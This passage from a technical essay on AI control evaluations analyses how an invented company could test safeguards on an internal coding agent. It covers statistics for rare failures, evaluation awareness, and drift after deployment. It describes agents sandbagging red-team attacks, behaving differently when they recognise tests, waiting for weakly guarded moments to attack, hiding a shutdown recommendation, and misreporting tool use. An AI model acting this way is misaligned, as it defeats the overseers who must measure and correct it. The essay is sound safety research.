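Clymer and colleagues chose a one-month response time arbitrarily, then used a simulation to check whether it was fast enough. Partway through the simulated deployment, the safeguards suddenly stop working. Actors who are in the middle of an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed they would have had without safeguards. With the example's parameters, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a one-month response was fast enough.

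The company would have less time in the invented case above. Once the safeguards failed, an attempt would again take only 10 days, so the chance of success would return to 12% within about 10 days. If the company took a month to respond, it would face the higher risk for roughly 20 days. The simulation also assumes that the failure does not attract more attempts, which seems optimistic. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle threats that develop too quickly for this kind of response.

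### What does not carry over to an internal agent

An internal agent does not give up just because a task takes days. In the invented case, the safeguards reduced the risk only because most people lost patience. If every attacker persisted for 30 days, the chance of success would be 20% with or without safeguards. A delay could still help against an agent if it used up the deployment period or gave staff more time to notice the attack, but the company would have to show that the delay had one of these effects.

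The baseline also differs, because people may attempt large-scale harm without an AI assistant, but an agent can't sabotage the company's code if it is never deployed. R(none) is therefore zero for harm caused by the agent, and the uplift equals the agent's total risk.

Combining the results of many red-team members makes sense when the real attackers are novices with a range of abilities. Copies of one agent have much the same abilities, so the company should use the results of its most successful red-team member, as it would with several stand-ins.

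An agent may need only one code change to cause serious harm, whereas the novice in the safety case needs many answers over weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is difficult to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm. A one-month response would also be far too slow for a change that does its damage within minutes, so the safeguards have to stop it before it goes live.

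The misuse safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. Clymer and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that a model with its own goals probably wouldn't want to help novices cause harm. A control evaluation can't rely on that argument because it assumes a hostile model. For the company in the running example, the red team's main result is the chance that an attack succeeds on one opportunity, and the 10,000 opportunities in the specification replace the novices' persistence.

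## Extrapolating from a small test to a large deployment

Suppose the invented company's red team directed a well-prepared stand-in to make 300 attacks, the safeguards stopped every one, and the scorers checked their work and found no mistakes. The company's specification allows at most a 1% chance that even one harmful change goes live in 10,000 opportunities. The deployment is more than 30 times as large as the test, and the company has no successful attacks from which to estimate a rate.

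### What 300 clean trials can support

Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds. If the attacks are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the safeguards will stop all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean test is possible at almost any value of p, but at high values it would take remarkable luck. Statisticians often draw the line at luck of one in 20, so they look for the value of p at which

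(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials with no successful attack, p could therefore be as high as 1%. One successful attack in 300 trials would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

This kind of limit means that if p were above 1%, a test this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that p is below 1%, but that chance also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

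If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attacks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The company's 300 clean trials are enough for a deployment in which the agent attacks once. If the agent attacks at all 10,000 opportunities and p is 1%, the company should expect around 100 successful attacks. Keeping the chance of any success below 1% in that deployment requires p to be about one in a million, and the company would need about 3 million clean trials to support that.

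The main obstacle to running 3 million trials might be human review rather than computing power, because the company can run many copies of the stand-in at the same time. Under the specification, a harmful change goes live unless the monitor flags it and a person rejects it, so 3 million clean trials require 3 million human rejections. At five minutes each, these would take one person 250,000 hours, or roughly 140 years of full-time work.

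### How often the agent attacks

The total risk is much lower if the company assumes that the agent seldom attacks. If the agent attempts harm at one opportunity in 10,000, the company should expect one attack in the whole deployment, and a success rate of 1% per attack gives a total risk of about 1%.

| Assumed share of opportunities at which the agent attacks | Expected attacks | Highest acceptable success rate | Clean trials needed |
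|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 2% | 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 |

The 2% in the middle row is close to the rate in Google DeepMind's scheming tests, but those tests may be weak evidence of how a coding agent behaves in real work.

The 300 trials could be more than enough or far too few, depending on how often the agent is assumed to misbehave, and a control evaluation was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. The company could try to support the assumption by watching the agent do honest work. But by the same 3/n rule, it would have to watch 30,000 opportunities without seeing an attempt, three times as many as the deployment contains.

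The same average rate of attack can also carry very different risks. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of success and the agent attacks at a random 2% of opportunities. Over the deployment it makes about 200 attacks, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that training has produced an agent that attacks every time, and a 98% chance that it has produced one that never attacks. The average rate of attack is the same, but the chance that at least one attack succeeds is only about 2%.

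A hostile agent that attacks rarely may be waiting for a good moment. Suppose one opportunity in 100 is so poorly guarded that any attack on it works, while attacks on the other 99 always fail. A red team that attacks at random will measure a success rate of 1%, but an agent that can recognise the weak spot can wait for it and succeed with a single attack. The company can't combine a low attack rate with an average success rate unless it has reason to think the agent can't choose its moment, or unless the red team was also free to choose.

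### When failures come together

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the test missed a weakness that the deployment will hit, such as a file format that the monitor can't read and that none of the test tasks used. If the weakness exists and the agent attacks at every opportunity, one of its attacks will almost certainly get through. The total risk is then about

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × [1 − (1 − p)^N].

After 3 million clean trials, the second part is at most about 1%, so the total is at most about 6%. After 3 billion, the total is still just over 5%, because the extra trials couldn't have revealed the weakness and so can't reduce the first part. To meet its 1% threshold, the company has to be more than 99% sure that the test has no such gap, and it can become surer only by testing different things or by examining the safeguards directly.

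The "× 1" in the formula is deliberately pessimistic. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend this approach as a minimum. An assessor who is unsure of an assumption can estimate the chance that it is false and count every such case as a failure.

Shared weaknesses also make it unreliable to estimate how often two monitors will both miss an attack by multiplying their separate miss rates. Suppose the company blocks any change that either monitor flags, and each monitor misses one attack in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same attack one time in a million, which is the rate the company needs. About 3,000 clean trials of each monitor would then seem to be enough. But if both monitors miss the same attacks, the combined rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

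*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this trap at NASA. Engineers there hoped to make flight software safer by having separate teams each write a version and letting the versions vote. In one example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate of joint failure were once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see one. They would conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the risk several hundredfold. The only sure way to measure joint failures is to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

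In practice, versions tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail too. An attack subtle enough to evade one monitor is probably difficult for another to catch, especially if both are language models with similar training.

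### What reliability engineers concluded

Aircraft designers had to deal with sample sizes this large long before AI developers did. Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours. Engineers would have to run a single copy for more than 1.1 million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to observe one failure.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely have to act and that engineers can test quickly. A system with the same reliability target that receives one input a day would need about 16 months of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. The invented company's agent is closer to this exception than to a flight computer, since it gets a high-stakes opportunity about every 26 minutes and the company can test many copies at once. But Butler and Finelli also warned that checking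 an answer often takes longer than producing it, and the company has this problem with its human reviewers.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. They showed that someone who begins with no useful knowledge, and then sees a program run for a time t₀ without failure, should give it a probability of

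t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving a further time t. After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50:50 chance of another 1,000. If attacks take the place of hours, 300 clean attacks give the company's safeguards a 300/10,300 chance, or about 3%, of surviving the next 10,000. For a 99% chance, it would need 990,000 clean attacks. This is a third of the 3 million from the earlier calculation, but no more practical.

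A company with strong reasons for confidence before the test can run fewer trials, but it has to justify that confidence. Past success justifies less confidence than people expect. If a method has worked in all of n earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works in the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again starting from ignorance. Five successful deployments would give 6/7, or 86%, and the company would need 98 to reach 99%. These figures hold only if the new project resembles the old ones and the company would have noticed any failures.

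### Taking the most pessimistic view that fits the evidence

A Bayesian calculation normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few experts can honestly supply one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a few statements of belief, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The assessor then considers every prior that agrees with those statements and reports the most pessimistic result, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

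Suppose an engineer at the invented company is 95% sure that at most one attack in a million succeeds, and makes no assumption about the other 5%. After 300 attacks with no successes, the worst case is that the other 5% falls entirely on a success rate of about one in 2,800. Safeguards that weak have a 90% chance of passing the test and a 97% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 attacks. The worst-case total risk of a failure in those 10,000 attacks is about 5.3%, so the test has barely helped. After 100,000 test attacks with no successes, the risk falls to about 1.2%. By relying on the engineer's belief, the company avoids most of the 3 million trials, but it now depends on that belief being well founded.

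This calculation still assumes independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, dropped that assumption. Their example was a nuclear power station's protection system, which had to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. They imagined an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that passes and failures come in clusters. As the system passed more tests without a failure, the assessor's worst-case confidence in it rose, peaked and then fell towards zero.

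A simpler case shows how a long run of clean trials can become evidence that the test doesn't work. Suppose the company thinks there is a 95% chance that its test is informative and that the real success rate is one in 10,000, and a 5% chance that the test is blind and would never register a success. After 300 clean trials, the chance that the test is blind is still about 5%. After 30,000 it is 51%, and after 100,000 it is 99.9%, because an informative test would have produced about ten successes by then. Salako and Zhao suggest two ordinary causes of such a run, either that the tests were too easy or that the scoring missed failures. In the most extreme kind of clustering they considered, running more tests adds no confidence.

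Their result is a worst case that assumes the assessor gives no weight to the possibility that the system is perfect. Salako and Zhao report that in preliminary work, allowing some chance of perfection brought the pessimistic and ordinary calculations much closer together. This helps less with AI safeguards than with a simple shutdown system, since nobody seriously expects a monitor built on a language model to be perfect. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) has since extended the method to the probability that a system will run without failure in future, which is closer to what a developer needs to know before a deployment.

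None of these methods produces evidence that the test did not contain. Littlewood and Strigini mainly recommended designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on extremely dependable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate protection. The invented company could likewise let the agent make only 100 of the 10,000 security-critical changes. Even if the agent attacked on all 100, 30,000 clean trials would be enough, compared with 3 million if it made all 10,000 changes.

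Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. Doubts about the test equipment and the scoring then become the main limit on confidence. The strongest claim that can be supported depends on the system and the evidence. They rejected the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that the limit for all software is one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. A developer that reaches the limit can deploy with limited confidence, decide not to deploy, or openly accept a weaker requirement. They regard the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence should not be stretched to cover.

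### Forecasting failures from near misses

A model can pass every query in a test but come closer to failing on some than on others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast failures that the test has not yet produced. It starts with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to that query shows the behaviour being tested for. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a test might comply once in 10,000 tries. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many responses to the same query. For a specific response, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

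In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few worst queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other extremes, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

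Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a probability distribution that describes maximum values.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 5 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 6 in 10,000. Their scores are −2.5 and −2.0, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is a score of −1.0, or a probability of 6.6%, even though the testers may never have seen a harmful response.

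Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. Some misses were large, since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50.

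Jones and colleagues compared the Gumbel-tail method with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The baseline underestimated the worst query's risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. They also forecast how often a model with an unusual system prompt would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and their method again did better than the baseline on most measures. They acknowledge that such answers might not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

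The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because Jones and colleagues drew both sets from one pool. They did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

### Later tests of the forecasts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to eleven newer open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

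Two things can cause an underestimate. The highest scores may curve away from the straight line used to extrapolate, or the deployment may contain a rare kind of input that is missing from the test. In an experiment on the second cause, a model had to keep a password secret, and about one prompt in 300 came from a family that was especially effective at extracting it. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, as they did here, the forecast can be wrong if the test is too small to include the rare, effective prompts.

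Schwarzer and Niekum also found that the standard way of ranking the highest test scores tends to push forecasts upwards. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. The size of this bias varies with the test and the model, so it is not a dependable safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model until its worst failures become easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. They caution that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

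Other researchers estimate the probability of a rare event by dividing it into a series of more likely steps. If 10% of random prompts produce a mildly bad response, 10% of those prompts produce a worse one, and so on, four steps reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000 without tens of thousands of trials. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to measure how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in deployment.

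OpenAI takes the opposite approach and starts from realistic inputs. The post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how the company replays past conversations with a new model before release. For GPT-5.4, when the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Eshra and colleagues point out that this method is less precise for sufficiently rare behaviours.

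The invented company could adapt these forecasts to its control evaluation. Each coding task would replace a query, and the chance that an attack on that task succeeds would replace the elicitation probability. The company could attack each of 900 tasks many times and forecast how vulnerable the weakest of 10,000 tasks would be. That figure matters more than the average if the agent can choose which task to attack. The forecast would still be unreliable if some of the weakest tasks were of a kind missing from the 900, and nobody has shown that the method works for long attacks on a monitored codebase.

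### Choosing a safety margin

Engineers often deal with uncertainty by building something stronger than they expect to need. A beam that can carry three times the expected load will probably cope with a load slightly higher than planned, because beams respond to load smoothly and predictably. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this approach works poorly for software, because a program can handle a million difficult inputs and still fail on an easy one. Testers often have no single kind of stress they can increase to show that a program has strength to spare.

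A margin for safeguards therefore has to account for a particular error. Using the upper limit of 1% instead of the observed rate of zero accounts only for bad luck in the 300 trials. A record of earlier forecasts can also justify a margin. If 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, multiplying each by ten would have covered the true value in at least 86% of cases. The company could use that factor for similar forecasts, but Schwarzer and Niekum's results are a reason not to use it for a different model and a different kind of prompt.

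Safety margins multiply when people add one at every stage. Suppose the company makes five cautious assumptions, each overstating the risk by a factor of three. Together they overstate it by a factor of 243, so a true risk of 0.1% becomes an estimate of about 24%. The company might then reject a safe deployment, or require so many human checks that reviewers stop doing them carefully. It might also be unable to compare safeguards, since a good protocol and a poor one would both appear far too dangerous. If the company recorded the size of each margin and the reason for it, it could see which margins cover the same error.

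Setting a stricter target as a precaution has a similar drawback. For an agent that always attacks, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.1% would increase the number of clean trials the company needs from 3 million to 30 million. As Littlewood and Strigini observe, overstating a requirement brings back the original problem that nobody can show the system meets it.

The company could instead divide its 1% between the risks it has measured and the weaknesses it may have missed. If it allows 0.5% for each and has good reason to expect only one attack, 600 clean trials would cover the measured risks. To cover the missed weaknesses, it would have to be 99.5% sure that the test had not missed one the agent could exploit.

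## Whether test results hold in the real deployment

The invented company ran its 300 clean trials in a test environment. To apply the result to 10,000 real opportunities, it has to assume an attack is no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the test. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found only weak support for a similar step.

A sound test result can fail to hold in deployment for three reasons. The model may recognise the test and behave differently because of it. The deployment may differ from the test from the start, perhaps because the agent has a tool that the testers left out. Or the deployment may match the test at first and then change. The company can look for initial differences by comparing the test with the planned deployment before launch, but it will notice later changes only if someone keeps checking. Neither kind of check reveals a model that behaves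 well only when it thinks it is in a test.

### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the output would go to a real user or to an evaluator. The paper reports each model's accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest in its family.

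These figures depend partly on the method. Every judge rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real sessions. Questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another, and using a fixed set of questions lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. A developer comparing two models this way could mistake a flaw in its questions for a difference between the models. Li and colleagues also assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

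*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a larger gap on OpenAI's own material. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions.

Testers can remove clues like these, but this may help less with larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their answers. Formatting and artificial-looking details fell from over 90% of the stated reasons in the smallest models to about 60% in the largest, while reasoning about the prompt's purpose and memories of known benchmarks rose to about 35%. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and all six models are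 far smaller than the agents that companies use internally. Still, the trend fits AISI's experience with its simulated version of Claude Code, where sensitive tasks continued to look like tests in a realistic setting. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise reports that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was.

### Awareness that models do not state

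Developers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites AISI results that show why this can mislead. When AISI asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so judging by those mentions alone would have made the newer model seem less aware.

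Researchers have therefore looked for evaluation awareness in models' internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the average difference in internal activity between prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an evaluator, and used this difference as a direction. In at least one layer of every model, activity along this direction separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7.

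The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge gave at least 93.9% of each model's outputs a score of zero for stated awareness. The internal signal poorly predicted which prompts would make a model mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

The internal signal may not represent awareness. Test questions tend to be tidier than real conversations, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes overwhelmingly respond to the structured format of benchmarks. To try to avoid this problem, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then applied three families of existing detection methods to the model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when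 the symbol would appear. The model mostly reacted to conspicuous test questions, which should have made the symbol easier to predict. For now, when a model doesn't mention a test, a developer can't show that it is unaware of the test by reading its reasoning or examining its internal activity.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model's belief about testing affects its behaviour. They added short notes to harmful and harmless requests in English and five Indian languages, then gave the requests to four open models.

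| Note added to the request | Change in refusals, harmful requests | Change in refusals, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the product | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| Responses are logged and an AI safety team reviews them | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| This is a formal AI safety evaluation | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

The explicit note raised refusals of harmful requests in all four models and all six languages. A model that recognises a safety test could therefore look safer than it is. However, a note announcing a safety test may also work as a hint to be careful, so its effect could be larger than when a model detects signs of a test without being told. Garg and colleagues also turned off reasoning in the models that had it.

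Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that a model's statements about being tested had little effect on its refusals. They identified the 5,000 neurons, the small units inside a network, whose activity changed most when a model mentioned being tested. Holding those neurons at their usual level cut the rate of such mentions from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. In one of the models, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, but the mentions explained only 4–10% of the decrease. Refusals fell even in runs where the model had never mentioned a test, and about half of the decrease came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. In earlier experiments where refusals fell after awareness was suppressed, the intervention may therefore have partly suppressed refusal itself.

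The two studies are compatible, because Garg and colleagues changed what the model had been told, while Feng and colleagues isolated the effect of what it wrote. A model can also act on a belief it never writes down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used two models trained to add a harmless kind of annotation to their code more often in tests. After they removed every detected mention of a test from the first model's reasoning, a gap of 7.0% between test and deployment remained. In the second model, the gap was 65.3%. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the figures do not indicate how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

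Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model more cautious. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. A model's behavior also depends on the purpose it attributes to the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, one model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. A developer can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to the measured risk, since that measurement may be too high or too low.

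### Which details of the environment matter

Behaviour can also change with details of the setting unrelated to testing. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at UK AISI (*Propensity Inference*, 2026) built eleven environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They varied twelve features independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six of the features were strategic, meaning they affected whether misbehaviour would serve the model's goals. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant material.

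The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and people's, telling it to avoid misaligned actions, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the behaviour. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had little effect, which is some evidence that the models were not carefully weighing consequences. Adding irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's misbehave less.

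A rate of misbehaviour measured under one set of instructions may be wrong under another, even if the model never suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues doubt whether their own results transfer to real use. They had to adjust the test environments until misbehaviour appeared, which made the environments less realistic, and some models visibly suspected a test. Their comparisons between features are probably more reliable than any single rate.

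### Why awareness still matters when the attacker has orders to attack

Evaluation awareness distorts propensity tests more than other tests, because they measure how the model chooses to behave. Suppose a model would misbehave at 5% of real opportunities, but recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. The measured rate will be 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate, and running more tests will make the company more confident in that figure without correcting it.

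A control evaluation avoids this error by having the stand-in attack on every run. But if the stand-in works out that the test will decide whether the safeguards are good enough, it might attack badly on purpose so that they pass. Suppose 4% of its attacks would succeed if it always tried its best, but it deliberately fails in half the runs. The measured success rate is then 2%, half of what it would be at full effort, and the safeguards look better than they are.

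The company can check for this by running the same attacks with and without a statement that the exercise is a simulation. If the success rates differ by more than chance would explain, it should use the higher one. Similar rates are only mildly reassuring, since the stand-in may have recognised the test both times. Training the stand-in on attacks in the test environment is a better remedy. The stand-in might still hold back elsewhere, but the company needs its best effort only in the test.

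### Changes that can void a result

Each of the changes below could be present on the first day or appear months later.

| Change | Assumption that fails | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | The red team could try every kind of attack open to the agent | The agent's logs contain a tool or permission missing from the specification |
| Longer tasks | Test sessions gave the attacker as much time and information as real ones | Real sessions are longer than the longest test sessions |
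| Many agents at once | One agent's results apply to a group | Agents exchange messages, share files or hand work to each other |
| Changed staff habits | Reviewers are as careful as they were in the test | Reviewers spend less time on each alert or miss planted dummy attacks |
| Altered safeguards | The control protocol in use is the one that passed | The running version differs from the stored one, or the alert rate jumps |
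| Updated model | The stand-in is at least as capable as the agent | The new agent beats the stand-in on a relevant skill |

Even forecasts based on real use may be unreliable when an agent gets new tools. OpenAI's simulated deployments replay conversations from an earlier model, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* warns against treating their success as evidence that they would remain accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. The old conversations may not include any situation in which a new tool could cause harm. If the invented company later lets its agent message staff, it will need to test the agent with new attacks that use messages.

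Longer tasks may make each opportunity to cause harm more dangerous, even if the number of opportunities stays the same. An agent that works on one project for three days learns more about the code than one that spends an hour on a test task, and it can spread a harmful change over several harmless-looking ones. A test that scored each change separately would miss this. The company could look at the longest 5% of real sessions and build new test tasks of that length.

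The evidence on groups of agents comes from studies of how they behave, not from tests of safeguards. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on twelve tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The teams met business goals better but followed their ethical rules less well. Agents that worked on a small part of a problem lost track of the rules that applied to the whole problem, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) builds on this work and examines diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for another to deal with.

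*Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems that matter for safety. The invented company has 200 engineers who might each run a copy of the agent on the same code. If its red team used one agent at a time, the test doesn't show whether two copies could make changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. The company should either test groups of agents or keep the agents apart.

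Safeguards can become much less effective as staff habits change, even if nobody decides to change anything. In the earlier example, a monitor flags 90% of attacks and reviewers reject 95% of the flagged ones, so 14.5% of attacks succeed. If months of false alarms reduce the reviewers' rejection rate to 70%, the safeguards stop only 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% of attacks, and 37% succeed. A check of the stored software version would not detect this drop, because the software has not changed.

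If the company changes the monitor, it can replay the recorded attacks from the original test. This takes little effort and will reveal some mistakes. But those attacks were designed for the old monitor, so even if the new one catches them all, a red team still has to look for attacks that exploit the new version.

### Detecting a change in an updated model

The company can compare a new model's skills with those of the stand-in, as it did before the first test. If its risk estimate also assumed that the agent seldom attacks, the company has to check whether the update changed the agent's behaviour.

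Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how easily such a check can miss a change. He fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice in which a chosen share of the answers was subtly harmful. He then asked the model about other matters, including whether it would turn down more resources or freedom than its task required. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the share of acceptable responses was 1.2 percentage points lower than after training on correct advice alone, which is within the margin of error. When he switched off the model's reasoning, the gap was 30.4 points.

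Companies sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. If a company tests an agent with reasoning on and later turns it off, the agent may behave quite differently, even though the model's weights are the same. The study used two small models and deliberately harmful training, so an ordinary update might have a much smaller effect.

Kaplan also measured the smallest change his method could detect. He questioned each unchanged model twice, and the two results typically differed by about 3 points. With reasoning on, his 30 groups of questions could reliably detect a drop of about 3 points on the resources questions. With reasoning off, the answers varied more, and similar comparisons could detect only drops of 6.5 points or more. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many groups of questions. A company that reports "no change" after an update should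 therefore say how large a change it could have missed. If its safety case assumes that the agent attacks at one in 10,000 opportunities, a method that can't detect changes smaller than 3 percentage points can't test that assumption.

### Checking forecasts against deployment records

A developer can write down what it expects from a deployment, then measure the same things once the deployment has begun. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, and used the same automated graders for both. Over three model releases, including two that it analysed afterwards, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

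That correlation overstates the method's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's method did about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The method was more useful when rates changed. By one measure of error, it beat that assumption for eight of the eleven behaviours whose rate had changed by at least half.

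The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, a 21-fold error. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, which let them separate errors caused by the simulated environment from errors caused by changes in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. If it had matched the real one perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A company whose forecast fails should check its test environment before it attributes the error to a change in usage.

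The invented company can't check its most important forecast this way, because it hopes to see no attacks in the deployment, but it can check the assumptions behind that forecast. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 1% of honest changes, so about 1,700 changes in the first month should produce about 17 alerts. With random variation, the count would usually fall between 9 and 25. If there are 60 alerts, the real work probably differs from the test tasks, and if there are only two, the monitor may have stopped reading some of the changes. The company can make similar forecasts for the length of sessions, the delay before the monitor responds and the time reviewers spend on each alert. It should decide beforehand how far off a forecast must be before it suspends the agent's work.

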